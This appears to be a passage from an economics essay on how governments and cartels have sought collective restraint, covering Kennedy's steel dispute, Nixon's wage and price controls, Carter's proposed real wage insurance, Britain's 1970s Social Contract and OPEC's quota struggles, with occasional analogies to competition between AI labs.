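The 30% margin is invented, and the example ignores long-term contracts and the cost of shipping steel across the country. But it fits what happened, since U.S. Steel backed down within hours of Bethlehem. It also suggests that the smaller producers could not have reversed the increase without Bethlehem. Fear of the government may have persuaded Bethlehem to back down. Share prices rallied in the 15 minutes after its retreat, according to Time's *Business Impact Comment*, so investors seem to have been more worried about a fight with the White House than about the lost revenue.

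Unlike most other kinds of restraint, price restraint can benefit a company whose competitors don't join in. A steel company that keeps its price down while others raise theirs wins customers, whereas an AI lab that holds back a better model loses them. Kennedy therefore needed enough steel companies to cooperate, but not all of them, and their idle mills gave them a selfish reason to do so.

Kennedy's 1962 victory over the steel companies lasted about a year. In April 1963 Wheeling, then described as the tenth-largest producer, raised selected prices by an average of $6 a ton, and the White House was silent for 48 hours (Time's *Steel It's Spelled Steele*). U.S. Steel then added $4.85 a ton to products that made up about 29% of its sales. Inland and Armco, which had not joined the 1962 increase, announced increases within hours (UPI's *Giant U.S. Steel Joins Price Hike*). U.S. Steel's increase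 averaged roughly $1.40 a ton across everything it sold, so the companies were still asking for much less than they had in 1962. The guideposts survived until 1966, when striking airline mechanics won raises of about 4.9% a year, above the guidepost of 3.2%.

### Nixon's freeze and the Pay Board

On 15 August 1971 Nixon froze most wages, prices and rents for 90 days. Unemployment was around 6% and prices were rising by about 4% a year. Congress had given him the power a year earlier in the Economic Stabilization Act, though he had said he did not want it.

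The freeze and most of the rules that followed exempted raw farm products. Farm prices move daily with the weather and the size of herds, and capping them tends to produce shortages. But the exemption left shoppers exposed to increases in food prices, which they noticed more than almost any others.

In November, Phase II replaced the freeze with limits on increases. A Pay Board of five union, five business and five public members set a general standard of 5.5% a year for pay increases. A Price Commission made up entirely of public members aimed to bring inflation down to 2.5%. The two figures were consistent if productivity grew by 3% a year, because labour costs per unit would then rise by about 2.5%. Companies could raise prices to cover higher costs, but their profit margins could not exceed the average of the best two of their last three financial years. The largest companies had to get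 approval in advance. In May 1972 the government exempted most firms with 60 or fewer employees because there were too many to supervise.

The Pay Board made an exception to its standard almost at once. In November 1971 it approved a first-year raise of about 15% for coal miners, with union and business members voting together. West Coast dockworkers won a 20.9% raise after a long strike, but in March 1972 the Board cut it to 14.9% over the objections of its union members. On 22 March George Meany, head of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, walked out with the leaders of the steelworkers and the machinists. Leonard Woodcock of the car workers left the next day. Of the union members, only Frank Fitzsimmons of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, stayed.

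The dock settlement alone does not explain the walkout, because a raise of 14.9% was still nearly three times the standard. Meany argued that the business and public members voted as a bloc, and that the government was holding down wages while prices, especially for food, kept rising. Employers enforced the pay limit because each gained by refusing a raise, but nobody had the same interest in policing grocery prices.

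Average hourly earnings rose by more than 6% in 1972 and consumer prices by 3.4%, so workers' purchasing power grew that year, contrary to the complaint about prices. It fell in 1973, when first-year raises in major union contracts averaged 5.8% while consumer prices rose by 8.7% and food prices by about 20%.

When union members left the wage board in 1951, they got a better deal and came back. When union members left Nixon's Pay Board, he conceded nothing. He cut the board to seven members, five of them public, kept Fitzsimmons as its only union member, and left the 5.5% pay standard in force. The country lost about 27 million working days to strikes in 1972, down from 48 million in 1971. Walking out is a weak way to escape a limit that still applies afterwards, and these limits were legally binding whether or not the unions took part. Nixon, unlike Truman, also did not depend on the unions'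 political support.

### The beef ceiling

Phase III, in January 1973, abolished the Pay Board and the Price Commission and left most companies to apply the standards themselves. Food prices were already climbing after poor harvests abroad and large Soviet purchases of American grain. Shoppers organised a meat boycott, and on 29 March Nixon capped the prices that processors, wholesalers and shops could charge for beef, pork and lamb, but not the price of live animals.

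Meat packers then had to buy cattle at uncontrolled prices and sell beef at a fixed price. Once they could no longer make a profit, they either bought fewer animals or offered less for them. In June Nixon froze prices again, this time for up to 60 days and without freezing wages. The price of feed could rise but the price of chicken could not, so some chicken farmers drowned chicks that would have cost more to raise than they would have sold for.

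In July the government lifted the freeze on other food but kept the beef ceiling until 12 September. Announcing the date gave ranchers who expected prices to rise afterward a reason to delay selling. For example, a 1,000-pound steer sold at 50 cents a pound in late July would bring $500. In six weeks it could gain 100 pounds while eating $50 worth of feed. At the same price it would then bring $550, or $500 after feed, so the rancher would gain nothing by waiting. At 55 cents a pound it would bring $605, or $555 after feed.

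Many ranchers did hold back their cattle that August. Packing plants closed or cut their hours, and shops ran short of beef. The government ended the price ceiling a couple of days early. The cattle, by then heavier, all came to market, and cattle prices fell sharply in the autumn. Ranchers who had waited longest often did badly as a result.

The ceiling failed partly because it covered only part of the supply chain. It did not bind ranchers, who could also delay their sales until it expired. If no end date had been announced, they would have had less reason to wait, but packers would still have been losing money on every animal.

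Phase IV, which began in August 1973, removed controls one industry at a time. Congress let the president's authority expire on 30 April 1974, except for controls on oil.

### What the controls did to prices

Consumer prices rose by 3.4% in 1972, 8.7% in 1973 and 12.3% in 1974. Food and oil would have become more expensive anyway, so economists can judge what the controls achieved only by estimating how prices would have moved without them.

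One way to estimate the controls' effect is to fit an equation for inflation to several decades of data, with variables for the periods when the controls were in force and when they ended. Applied to data from 1954 to 1980, this method suggests that by the end of 1972 the controls had lowered the price level by about 3%, and that prices then returned roughly to where they would have been without the controls. Its weakness is that it attributes to the controls the effects of anything else unusual that happened in the same months. Another method fits the equation only to data from before August 1971 and projects it forward, which assumes that the economy kept working the same way.

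Alan Blinder and William Newton, in *The 1971–1974 Controls Program and the Price Level* (1981), measured how much of the consumer price index the controls covered each month instead of treating the controls as either on or off. This matters because coverage changed repeatedly. The measure also let them estimate how fast prices caught up as the government released them. They found that by February 1974 the controls had lowered prices other than food and energy by 3–4%. Catch-up increases then reversed much or all of that reduction, leaving those prices between zero and 2% below the level they would otherwise have reached.

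Lowering the price level by 3.5% over two and a half years takes about 1.4 percentage points a year off inflation. If 2.5 points of that reduction are reversed within one year, inflation that year is 2.5 points higher than it would have been. Blinder and Newton estimate that the end of controls explains most of the burst of double-digit inflation in these prices in 1974. The controls therefore delayed inflation more than they prevented it.

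These estimates may overstate the programme's effect because they take the government's budget and monetary policy as given. If the controls made Nixon and the Federal Reserve more willing to stimulate the economy before the 1972 election, then the controls caused some of the inflation that the estimates treat as independent of them. However, Blinder and Newton's range includes a lasting reduction of up to 2% in the price level. Still, much of the slowdown was temporary, and the unions had some reason to doubt that it would last.

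### Carter's offer to insure wages

Carter announced a voluntary programme on 24 October 1978, in a year when consumer prices rose by 9%. Under its terms (White House, 1978), companies were to limit increases in pay and benefits to an average of 7% a year for each group of employees, such as the members of one union at a company. Workers who earned under $4 an hour and contracts already signed were exempt. Each company was also to keep its average price increase half a percentage point below its average annual increase in 1976–77.

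The two standards were again meant to match. A 7% pay rise, plus 0.5 points for higher payroll taxes and minus 1.75 points for productivity, would raise labour costs per unit of output by 5.75%, the same as the price rise implied by the price standard. The White House expected total inflation of 6% to 6.25% even if most people kept to the standards, partly because contracts already signed were exempt and companies could not control some of their costs. A worker who accepted 7% would therefore come out slightly ahead of inflation if everyone else kept to the standards, and would fall behind it if they did not.

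Carter proposed "real wage insurance" to remove that risk. If inflation exceeded 7%, workers in groups that had kept to the pay standard would get a tax rebate equal to their pay multiplied by the excess over 7%. The Heritage Foundation's *An Analysis of the Carter Anti-Inflation Program* describes it as a way to make the wage guideline more palatable.

A worker who earns $15,000 and accepts a 7% raise will earn $16,050. If prices rise by 9%, the worker needs $16,350 to buy as much as before, $300 more than the new salary. The rebate is 2% of the old salary, which is also $300. If prices rise by 7% or less, the raise covers the increase and the worker gets no rebate.

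This assurance is unusual because the worker does not have to know whether anyone else is complying. In the two-developer example, a developer that restrains itself while the other races gets 0. Suppose an insurer raises that to 1, which is what each developer gets when both race. In the assurance game, restraint is then at least as good as racing, however little the developer trusts its rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is still worse if there is any chance that the rival will restrain itself, because racing alone yields 4. Such insurance could therefore persuade a union that feared falling behind, but not one that hoped to get ahead.

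Arthur Okun of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, had earlier proposed paying for restraint more directly. Time's *Business Search for Stagflation Remedies* reports that companies would get a 5% rebate on their income tax for holding wage increases to 6% and price increases to 4%. Their employees would get a tax cut of 1.5% of pay, up to $225. Carter's chief economic adviser, Charles Schultze, at first wanted to adopt the plan. It would have required the government to pay whenever companies met the limits, whereas Carter's plan would have paid only if inflation stayed high and so looked cheap as long as people expected the programme to succeed.

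### Why Congress did not enact it

The bill sent to Congress in January 1979 limited the government's potential cost by covering only the first $20,000 of pay and at most 3 percentage points of inflation above 7%. Carter asked for "prompt adoption" in his economic message that month. The House Ways and Means Committee held hearings but never sent the bill to the floor.

The likely cost was a large part of the reason. Americans earned about $1.2 trillion in wages and salaries in 1979. If half of that had qualified, each point of inflation above 7% would have cost the Treasury $6 billion, up to a maximum of $18 billion. In the same programme, Carter had promised to bring the 1980 deficit below $33 billion. Inflation was already above 7% and rising when the committee met, so the expense was nearly certain. Prices rose 13% in 1979, and without a cap the original formula would have cost twice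 the bill's maximum.

The bill would also have paid rebates to workers who gave up no pay. Workers whose employer was going to give them a 5% raise anyway would have qualified, as would an individual who got a 12% raise, if the group's average stayed at 7%. Employers would have had to certify each group, and the tax authorities would have had to check the certifications.

The rebate protected workers against price increases that no American union or company could have prevented. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Economy in 1979* (1980) reports that energy prices rose by 36.5% that year after OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, raised its prices. Consumer prices apart from energy, housing purchase and finance, and the farm value of food rose by 8.1%. A rebate tied to that smaller figure would have paid $165 to the worker earning $15,000. It would have been affordable but would have left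 the worker exposed to higher petrol prices.

Few of the workers the insurance rebate was meant for campaigned for it. Most union leaders followed Meany, who wanted compulsory controls on every kind of income, in denouncing the guidelines, according to a hostile review of the programme's first year from the free-market Independent Institute. Strong unions also had less need of the insurance, because many of their contracts already raised pay with the cost of living. When the White House judged whether a contract complied, it valued those clauses as if inflation would be 6%. A union with such a clause could therefore officially comply and still get larger raises if inflation was higher. The rebate was also worth less than a raise of the same size, because it would be paid only once, while a raise carries over into later years' pay.

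### The standards without the insurance

The pay and price standards went ahead without the insurance. By April 1979, 447 of the 500 largest industrial companies had promised to comply. The Independent Institute's review suggests some of them hoped to use the 7% limit against unions. It also calls the standards voluntary in name only, because the government threatened to withhold contracts worth more than $5 million and to publish the names of offenders.

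The threat was hard to carry out. About 1,500 companies had to send in detailed reports, and the Council on Wage and Price Stability had 41 people to read them. In June it declared that the oil company Amerada Hess was not complying. On 3 July the Pentagon awarded Hess a $77 million contract for jet fuel, because buying elsewhere would have cost $49 million more. Hess then agreed to the standard and kept the contract.

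In the spring the Teamsters asked for about twice what the pay standard allowed. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Council, warned that their response to the standard would affect how quickly the administration deregulated trucking. After a 12-day stoppage they won a contract that the Council valued at 22.5% over three years, exactly 7% a year compounded. The Council reached that figure by leaving out some pension and health costs and part of the wage increase, and by assuming 6% inflation. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editors put the real total between 27% and 31.5%. Kahn admitted to "bending of the standards". Rubber workers soon won about 27% even by the Council's method, and the car workers' leader told the government's negotiators to stay away.

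Workers as a whole were much more restrained than these contracts suggest. Hourly compensation in private business outside farming rose by 8.8% in 1979, hardly faster than in 1976, although inflation had more than doubled. The Council of Economic Advisers credited wage restraint with limiting the underlying rate of inflation. Unemployment was steady at just under 6%, so a slump does not explain the restraint. Long contracts may explain part of it, since they tend to make pay lag when prices jump. Hourly compensation lost about 3.5% of its buying power that year. Under the insurance, the government would have made up much of that loss for workers who had complied.

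By the autumn the 7% standard was losing its remaining support. Time's *Carter is flirting with no-standard standards* calculated that inflation since the spring had cost someone earning $20,000 about $1,210. By then Carter had reached a "National Accord" with the AFL-CIO, which gave union leaders seats on a new Pay Advisory Committee. In March 1980 the administration replaced the 7% standard with a range of 7.5% to 9.5%.

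## Britain's bargain with the unions, 1974 to 1979

Britain's Labour government offered concessions in return for wage restraint more openly than any American administration did. It made an agreement, called the Social Contract, with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of most British unions. Under it, the government provided new labour laws, subsidies, price controls and eventually tax cuts. The TUC agreed to numerical pay limits for two years from August 1975. The government then set limits without the TUC's agreement for another two years, and the last of these collapsed in the winter of 1978–79.

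### The government pays first

Labour and the TUC worked out the bargain while the Conservatives under Edward Heath were in power. Heath's Industrial Relations Act of 1971 had put unions under a special court, and he later limited pay by law. A miners' strike against those limits led him to call the election of February 1974, which he lost. The unions were therefore suspicious of any incomes policy, a government programme to hold down pay. Labour and the TUC said in a joint statement that only a much fairer distribution of wealth could convince workers that such a policy was not "some kind of trick". The statement is quoted in Union Communiste's *The Labour governments of the 1970s and the working class*, a hostile history from the far left.

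Labour promised not to limit wages by law, and it delivered most of its side of the bargain early. It repealed Heath's act within five months, froze council rents for a year and kept his price controls. It also raised pensions, food subsidies and taxes on high incomes, according to Phenomenal World (2024). The Employment Protection Act of 1975 introduced maternity pay and made employers consult unions before redundancies.

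The TUC asked its member unions to seek only enough to keep up with prices, and to leave 12 months between raises. It set no figure, and a union that ignored the advice faced no penalty. Heath told Parliament in December 1974 that wage rates had risen one and three-quarter times as much as prices since March (Hansard, 1974). His own policy had contributed to the rise by encouraging contracts that raised pay automatically when prices passed set thresholds. But the unions had already received much of what they wanted, and none had reason to settle for 15% while others were getting 30%.

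Pay raises across the economy then pushed up prices for everyone. Denis Healey, the chancellor of the exchequer, later said that pay rose by a record 29% in 1975 but living standards did not rise at all.

### Six pounds a week

By the summer of 1975 inflation was above 25% and the pound was falling. In July the TUC's General Council voted 19 to 13 for a limit of £6 a week on raises, and no raise for anyone earning more than £8,500 a year. The £6 raises came to about 10.5% of the national pay bill.

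A flat sum was easy to check because any union could see whether another group had received more than £6, without arguing about percentages or special cases. This mattered because British unions settled at different times of year, and a union that settled in August risked seeing others get far more in the spring. The prime minister, Harold Wilson, told Parliament that early settlers could legitimately demand protection against this (Hansard, 1975). He ruled out exceptions and kept the 12-month gap between settlements.

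The penalties fell on employers. If a company broke the limit, the price controls would not let it recover any of the raise from customers. Suppose a company could pass on the whole cost of a £6 weekly raise. If it paid £9 instead, it would have to absorb the full £9 for each worker, so the extra £3 would cost it £9. The government could also refuse grants and contracts to employers that overpaid, and it had drafted a law making overpayment illegal in case these measures failed.

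In return for the limit, Wilson extended the price controls, delayed cuts in food subsidies at a cost of £70 million, and spent £80 million holding down council rents. He also promised to try to keep price increases on important household goods to about 10%. In April 1976 Healey said he knew of no one being paid more than the limit allowed (Hansard, 1976). Ministers had an interest in saying so, but the contrast with the previous year is large enough to make his claim convincing.

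### Tax cuts for a lower limit

In his April 1976 Budget, Healey offered about £1,300 million in income tax cuts. Of these, £370 million were unconditional, but the rest depended on the TUC agreeing to a new pay limit of around 3%. If it insisted on a higher limit, he would cut taxes by less.

Hansard (1976) records Healey's calculations for workers on average pay. He compared the 3% limit with one that allowed another £3 a week. The lower limit would reduce prices by 2% by the end of 1977, saving these workers about £2 a week. The tax cuts as a whole were worth as much as a raise of 68p to a single man, £1.48 to a married man and £2.84 to a couple with two children. A married man would therefore give up £3 and get back about £3.48, while a single man would get back only about £2.68. The couple with children would get back about £4.84, but £1.36 of that came from higher child allowances,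 which Healey was granting whatever the TUC decided.

These sums explain why the TUC might accept the offer, but not why an individual union would keep to it. Lower prices would help everybody and the tax cuts would go to every taxpayer, so a union that won the extra £3 while the others held back would still get nearly all the benefits of their restraint. Carter's proposed real wage insurance, by contrast, would have paid only workers whose own group had complied. The British offer made sense because the TUC negotiated for most organised workers at once, and the penalties on employers were meant to stop individual unions from getting more. In June, Healey acknowledged that the unions' sacrifice would also benefit millions of people who did not belong to them (Hansard, 1976).

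In May the TUC agreed to raises of 5%, with a minimum of £2.50 a week and a maximum of £4. That would add about 4.5% to the pay bill, one and a half times what Healey had asked for, but he gave the full tax cuts anyway. He argued that the new limit had no loopholes, not even for workers who agreed to more productive methods. He also cancelled an increase in the price of school meals, a step the TUC considered very important, according to Hansard (1976).

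### The four limits

The table compares the limits with changes in pay and prices. The earnings figures are rounded and include overtime, promotions and other payments that could rise faster than basic rates.

| Pay round, August to July | Limit | Rise in average earnings | Inflation near the end of the round | Real earnings before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | £6 a week, about 10.5% | About 14% | 12.9% | Roughly unchanged |
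| 1976–77 | About 4.5% | About 9% | 17.7% | Down about 7% |
| 1977–78 | 10% | About 14% | 7.4% | Up about 6% |
| 1978–79 | 5% | About 14% | 11.4% | Up slightly |

Earnings rose about four percentage points more than the pay limit allowed in each of the first three years, and about nine points more in the fourth.

The second year was the hardest for workers. The pound fell sharply in 1976, which made imports more expensive, and inflation rose again while the pay limit stayed the same. The government cut public spending before it got a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that December, and made more cuts in return for the loan, according to Progress in Political Economy's *But did labour really make neoliberalism*. Unions had accepted low raises partly to get lower prices and better public services, but they were getting less of both.

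### Skilled workers lose their advantage

The first two limits gave the lowest-paid workers the largest percentage raises. Ministers and some union leaders were proud of this, but it narrowed the gaps in pay between more and less skilled workers, known as differentials.

The £6 raise took a worker who earned £40 a week in July 1975 to £46, and one who earned £80 to £86. The next year the first got the minimum raise of £2.50 and the second got the maximum of £4, which took them to £48.50 and £90. Over the two years the lower-paid worker's wage rose by 21% and the higher-paid worker's by 12.5%, while prices rose by about a third. Not counting tax cuts or any extra overtime, the first lost about 9% of their buying power and the second about 15%.

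On the day Wilson announced the £6 limit, Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative leader, warned that workers would try to restore differentials "at all costs" when it ended. Toolmakers at British Leyland, the state-owned car company, struck to restore theirs before the limits ended, staying out for about a month in early 1977. The government had been unable to make exceptions for workers like them because the limits were kept simple, which also made them easy to check.

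Healey tried another conditional tax cut in the 1977 Budget. According to Hansard (1977), the full package was worth £2¼ billion and depended on a third pay agreement. This time the TUC would not agree to a figure for pay rises. It promised only to keep the 12-month gap between settlements, so that groups that had settled late under the old limit could not reopen their contracts. Healey cut the basic rate of income tax by one penny in the pound instead of the two he had offered.

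The government now set a 10% limit on its own. It presented this as a target for the rise in total earnings, but according to Hansard (1978) the Conservatives complained that ministers were enforcing it rigidly on individual settlements. Firefighters went on strike for a 30% raise that winter, and the government brought in troops to replace them. The TUC had not agreed to the limit, but it still helped to hold pay down by voting not to campaign for the firefighters, because it wanted to preserve its relationship with the government.

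Falling inflation made this third year much better for workers. In July 1978 Healey said that living standards had risen by some 5% for most people, partly because of tax cuts, according to Hansard. But living standards were recovering from a low level. According to James Prior, the Conservative employment spokesman, a two-child family on average earnings took home £71.40 a week in 1973–74 and £64.90 in 1977–78 at constant prices, a fall of 9%.

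### Ford and the vote in Parliament

In July 1978 James Callaghan, who had replaced Wilson as prime minister in 1976, asked for a fourth year of pay restraint, with a limit of 5%. The TUC rejected it. Union leaders warned him that they could not hold their members to it through the winter. Many expected him to call an autumn election and loosen the limit if he won, but in September he announced that there would not be one.

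The 5% figure was below the inflation rate of nearly 8%. Roy Hattersley, the prices minister, said that settlements of 5% would raise total earnings by 7% or 8%, so living standards would stay about the same. That was true on average, but a hospital porter with no bonus or extra overtime would get only 5% and become poorer. The government allowed larger raises if they left people earning no more than £44.50 a week. It also kept its controls on prices and dividends, but offered nothing new on the scale of the 1976 tax cuts.

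Ford's British workers went on strike in September, after the company offered them a 5% pay rise. Many private employers treated Ford's annual settlement as a guide for their own. Ford could afford to pay more. Ron Thomas, a Labour MP, pointed out that it had made a profit of £300 million and asked how holding down its workers' pay would transfer money to the low-paid. Ford would keep what it saved unless it cut its prices. After two months, with 57,000 workers on strike, the company settled for 17% and accepted that the government would penalise it.

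The government said it would withhold discretionary grants and contracts from Ford and 220 other companies that had broken the limit. The Conservatives challenged this in Parliament, where Prior argued that ministers were using powers granted for other purposes and choosing in secret whom to punish. He said that penalties under a pay law would be "an entirely different matter", though his party would not have been keen on such a law. Labour had won the unions' cooperation partly by promising not to pass one, and that promise weakened its case for punishing employers.

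The Conservatives had tried a similar motion in February, when Labour still had a pact with the Liberal Party. By December the pact had ended, and the Liberals voted against the government. The House of Commons rejected the penalties by 285 votes to 283 (Hansard, 1978). The next day Callaghan won a vote of confidence but gave up penalties against private companies. He said Parliament was "tying one hand behind our backs" (Hansard, *Government policy*).

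### The winter strikes

After the vote, the government could not hold private employers to the 5% limit, but it still controlled the pay of its own workers. Some Labour MPs had already complained that the policy was hardest on public employees and on weak companies that needed state aid. Now public employees such as nurses and dustmen also had to compete for living standards with private-sector workers whose raises had no limit.

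Oil tanker drivers settled for a pay rise of about 15%. Lorry drivers struck in January 1979 and won up to 20%. On 22 January around 1.5 million public workers stopped work for a day. Longer strikes left rubbish in the streets, limited many hospitals to emergency cases and, in Liverpool, stopped burials. National union leaders had not planned many of these strikes and often could not end them. In February council workers accepted a deal worth roughly twice the limit, and in March the government set up a commission to compare public workers' pay with pay for similar jobs elsewhere.

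Callaghan's government lost a vote of confidence by one vote on 28 March, and Thatcher won the election in May. Almost two years earlier, Davenport (1977) had observed in *Second thoughts* that a wage explosion would hurt Callaghan, not Thatcher. The unions lost more from the breakdown than they could have gained in one pay round, because Thatcher's governments later restricted strikes and picketing by law.

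### The freeze of 1948 to 1950

An earlier Labour government had tried a simpler bargain. In February 1948 Clement Attlee asked for no general increase in wages or profits unless output rose at least as much, and for lower prices wherever possible, according to Hansard (1949). The TUC had not agreed to this beforehand, but its unions accepted it in March on condition that the government also restrained prices and profits.

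Harold Wilson, then 31, was the minister responsible for many of the price controls. In February 1948 he signed orders covering 160 kinds of goods, from umbrellas to television sets. Manufacturers needed his department's consent to raise their prices to cover wage agreements made after 4 February, according to The Press' *British Prices and Profits* (1948). In 1975 he used much the same method to discourage employers from overpaying.

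The wage freeze of 1948 had no legal force, but the unions kept to it fairly well until the government devalued the pound in September 1949, which raised the price of imports. The chancellor, Sir Stafford Cripps, asked the unions for stricter restraint, but by April 1950 he admitted that the policy became harder to apply the longer it went on, according to Hansard (1950). That September the TUC's congress voted against continuing it.

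A falling pound weakened both bargains. The unions wanted stable prices in return for stable wages, but neither government could control the price of imported food and raw materials.

### Did the bargain work or only postpone the raises?

Those who think the bargain worked point to inflation, which fell from almost 27% in August 1975 to 7.4% in June 1978. In February 1978 Healey said, as quoted in a later debate in Hansard, that the cooperation of unions and employers was by far the most important reason for the fall. They argue that the government broke the arrangement by cutting public spending and letting real pay fall, and then by demanding a fourth year of pay restraint on terms the TUC had rejected.

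The timing doesn't fit that account perfectly. Real pay fell most in 1976–77, when the unions kept to their agreement, and the policy collapsed after a year in which real pay had risen. The losses may have taken time to produce a revolt, since workers had not yet fully recovered them. The government might also have kept the unions' support in 1978 with a limit nearer 8%, the top of the range some union leaders had suggested.

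A less favourable reading is that the limits only delayed raises that workers would eventually get. Wilson accepted in 1975 that leaving such a policy would be difficult, and called this the "re-entry" problem. The economists Brian Henry and Paul Ormerod studied British incomes policies from 1961 to 1977 and concluded in 1978 that workers made up the lost raises soon after each policy ended. Their data stopped before this policy ended, but average earnings rose by about 15% in 1979 and 20% in 1980.

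Not all of that was catching up. Oil prices more than doubled, and Thatcher's government raised the main sales tax from 8% to 15% in June 1979, which gave unions new reasons to ask for more. Her government also honoured large awards from Callaghan's pay commission. Those awards are the clearest case of postponed raises, because they were meant to close gaps that had opened while Labour held down public pay.

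Even a postponement could have been useful in 1975. Healey argued that without the £6 limit, foreign confidence in Britain would have collapsed and hundreds of thousands more people would have lost their jobs. Nobody can test that claim directly, but when pay and prices are pushing each other up, inflation can fall without making workers as a whole much poorer if everyone pauses together. The first year's figures are consistent with this, since real earnings hardly changed while inflation halved, but the second year's figures are not.

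The essay *Incomes Policy Hegemony 1970s* argues that the inflation of 1974–75, not the winter of 1978–79, was the decisive moment for the labour movement. If so, the government's worst mistake came in the first year, when it made concessions in return for pay restraint without setting a figure or any means of enforcing it. A pay limit then might have prevented some of the inflation that later limits had to bring down.

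Australia tried a modified version of the bargain from 1983 to 1996. Ralph Willis, the minister who introduced it, had studied the Social Contract in Britain and thought it fairly successful until the government insisted on an unrealistic 5% limit on pay rises. The Australian government and unions renegotiated their agreement several times, with the unions accepting wage restraint in return for tax cuts and pension contributions. This supports the view that such a bargain can last if the government keeps offering something in return, although Australia also had a national tribunal whose wage decisions were legally binding.

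## OPEC and the oil producers outside it

Governments that limited wages could fine an employer or seize a factory, but oil-exporting countries have no authority above them. Some of them have still held back oil together, on and off, for more than forty years. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), founded in 1960 by Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, limits its members' output to keep the price up. Producers outside it get the same higher price and can sell as much as they like.

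### When a partial cartel is stable

A cartel is a group of sellers that act together to raise the price. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) study a cartel in an industry of identical firms. The cartel sets the price, and each outsider produces as much as is profitable at that price. Members have to produce less, so an outsider always earns more than a member. They quote the economist George Stigler, who wrote that the promoter of a merger would get "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from other firms.

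This doesn't mean that every member wants to leave, because a departure lowers the price for everyone. Write *M*(*k*) for what each member earns when the cartel has *k* firms, and *O*(*k*) for what each outsider earns. The cartel is stable if it meets two conditions:

- No member gains by leaving: *O*(*k* − 1) ≤ *M*(*k*).
- No outsider gains by joining: *M*(*k* + 1) ≤ *O*(*k*).

With a finite number of identical firms, at least one size of cartel is always stable, but that cartel may be very small. In d'Aspremont and colleagues' example, where each extra unit costs more to produce than the last, the stable cartel has three members whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. The table applies their formulas to ten firms, each of which would earn 100 without a cartel.

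| Firms in the cartel | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 10 | 133.3 | – |

The cartel stays at three of the ten firms because no firm would earn more by switching on its own. A member's earnings would fall from 102.3 to 102.0 if it left, and an outsider's would fall from 104.7 to 104.2 if it joined. All ten firms would earn far more if they all joined, but the three-firm cartel raises the price by only 2.3%.

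### Five equal firms

Restraint can even leave the group worse off. In *Losses from Merger*, Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980) assume that every firm can expand at a constant cost per unit and chooses its output taking the others' output as given. If there are five firms and the profit on each unit is 60 minus the industry's total output, each firm produces 10 units at a profit of 10 per unit, for a total profit of 100.

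Now three of them choose their output jointly. If the two outsiders kept producing 20 units between them, the three would cut their total from 30 to 20, the profit per unit would rise to 20, and the three would earn 400 in total instead of 300. But the higher profit per unit leads the outsiders to expand, and the three respond by cutting further. Output settles with the three producing 15 units in total and each outsider also producing 15. The profit per unit is then 15, so the three earn 225 between them, a quarter less than before. Each outsider also earns 225, 2.25 times as much as before.

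If four of the five restrain themselves, together they produce 20 units, and the outsider also produces 20. The four earn 400 in total, the same as when they acted separately, while the outsider's profit quadruples. Salant and colleagues find that under these assumptions a group with less than 80% of the firms always loses by restraining itself, however many firms the industry has.

The three lose money because they don't foresee how the outsiders will respond. If they did, and could commit to an output in advance, they would do best to keep producing 30 units and earn 300 as before. Four firms with the same foresight and ability to commit would cut their output from 40 units to 30 and raise their profit by an eighth.

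Salant and colleagues first noticed such losses in a computer model of the world oil market. OPEC has never had close to 80% of that market. In 2025 it produced 35% of the world's crude oil, according to the US Energy Information Administration's article *UAE's exit from OPEC+ reduced the group's share of crude oil production* (2026). Restraint can still pay because outsiders need time to expand. Most new oilfields take years to develop and cost more than old ones, so the delay matters in oil the way catch-up time matters in AI.

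Suppose a group supplies half the world's oil and wants a price 10% higher. In the first year, consumers buy 1% less and outsiders produce 1% more. The group must cut its sales by 3%, but its revenue rises by nearly 7%. A few years later, people have bought smaller cars and outsiders have opened new fields. If both responses have grown to 5%, the group must cut its sales by 15% in total, and its revenue is 6.5% lower than at the start. If one member with a sixth of the world market makes the whole cut alone, its sales fall by 9% in the first year and eventually by 45%. These percentages are invented, but Saudi Arabia was in this position in the early 1980s.

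### Saudi Arabia's cuts and the 1986 collapse

The price of oil rose above $35 a barrel in 1980, after the Iranian revolution and the start of the Iran–Iraq war. Demand fell, and producers outside OPEC, notably in the North Sea and Mexico, increased their output. OPEC tried to keep the price up by cutting its output from about 30 million barrels a day to less than 15 million between 1980 and 1985, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The price of oil and OPEC*. Several members sold more than their quotas or offered secret discounts, which left Saudi Arabia to compensate as the "swing producer", adjusting its output to keep the price steady.

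Oil & Gas 360's *The 1980s* reports that Saudi Arabia produced more than 10 million barrels a day until August 1981 but only 2.3 million in August 1985. This drop was about half of OPEC's total cut. At official prices of roughly $32 a barrel in 1981 and $28 in 1985, the value of Saudi output fell from about $320 million a day to $64 million.

Griffin and Neilson's *The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards* (1994) concludes that Saudi Arabia gave up its role as swing producer when its profits fell below what it would have earned if every OPEC member had chosen its own output. The first stability condition had failed for OPEC's most important member. In late 1985 Saudi Arabia raised production and began tying the price of its crude to what refiners got for their products, which protected refiners from losses if prices fell. Other members followed, and oil fell from nearly $30 a barrel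 to less than $10.

Saudi Arabia suffered less from the price war than its rivals because it had so much idle capacity. It could roughly double its output while the price halved, as the *Editors' Summary* (1986) of a Brookings Institution journal explains, but other producers had little extra oil to sell and lost much of their revenue. That made the price war a credible punishment, but Gately (1986) calculated that at $12 a barrel even Saudi Arabia and its neighbours would lose revenue, and so expected OPEC's new agreement that August to succeed.

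OPEC cut its quotas again in December, from 16.8 million barrels a day to 15.8 million, and aimed for a price of $18 a barrel. The price held despite more claims of cheating, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's deal is 1986 revisited*. Saudi Arabia accepted a price about a third lower than under the old arrangement, which gave outsiders less reason to drill, and it no longer made up for other members' cheating. Griffin and Neilson find that it instead followed a tit-for-tat strategy, raising its own output when other members cheated too much.

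### Shale and the move to OPEC+

In the 2010s, producers outside OPEC became much quicker to respond. American companies learned to extract oil from shale by fracturing the rock, and a shale well takes months rather than years to bring into production. In November 2014, with the price already falling, OPEC decided not to cut production. Many analysts thought it wanted to drive shale companies out of business. Oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016.

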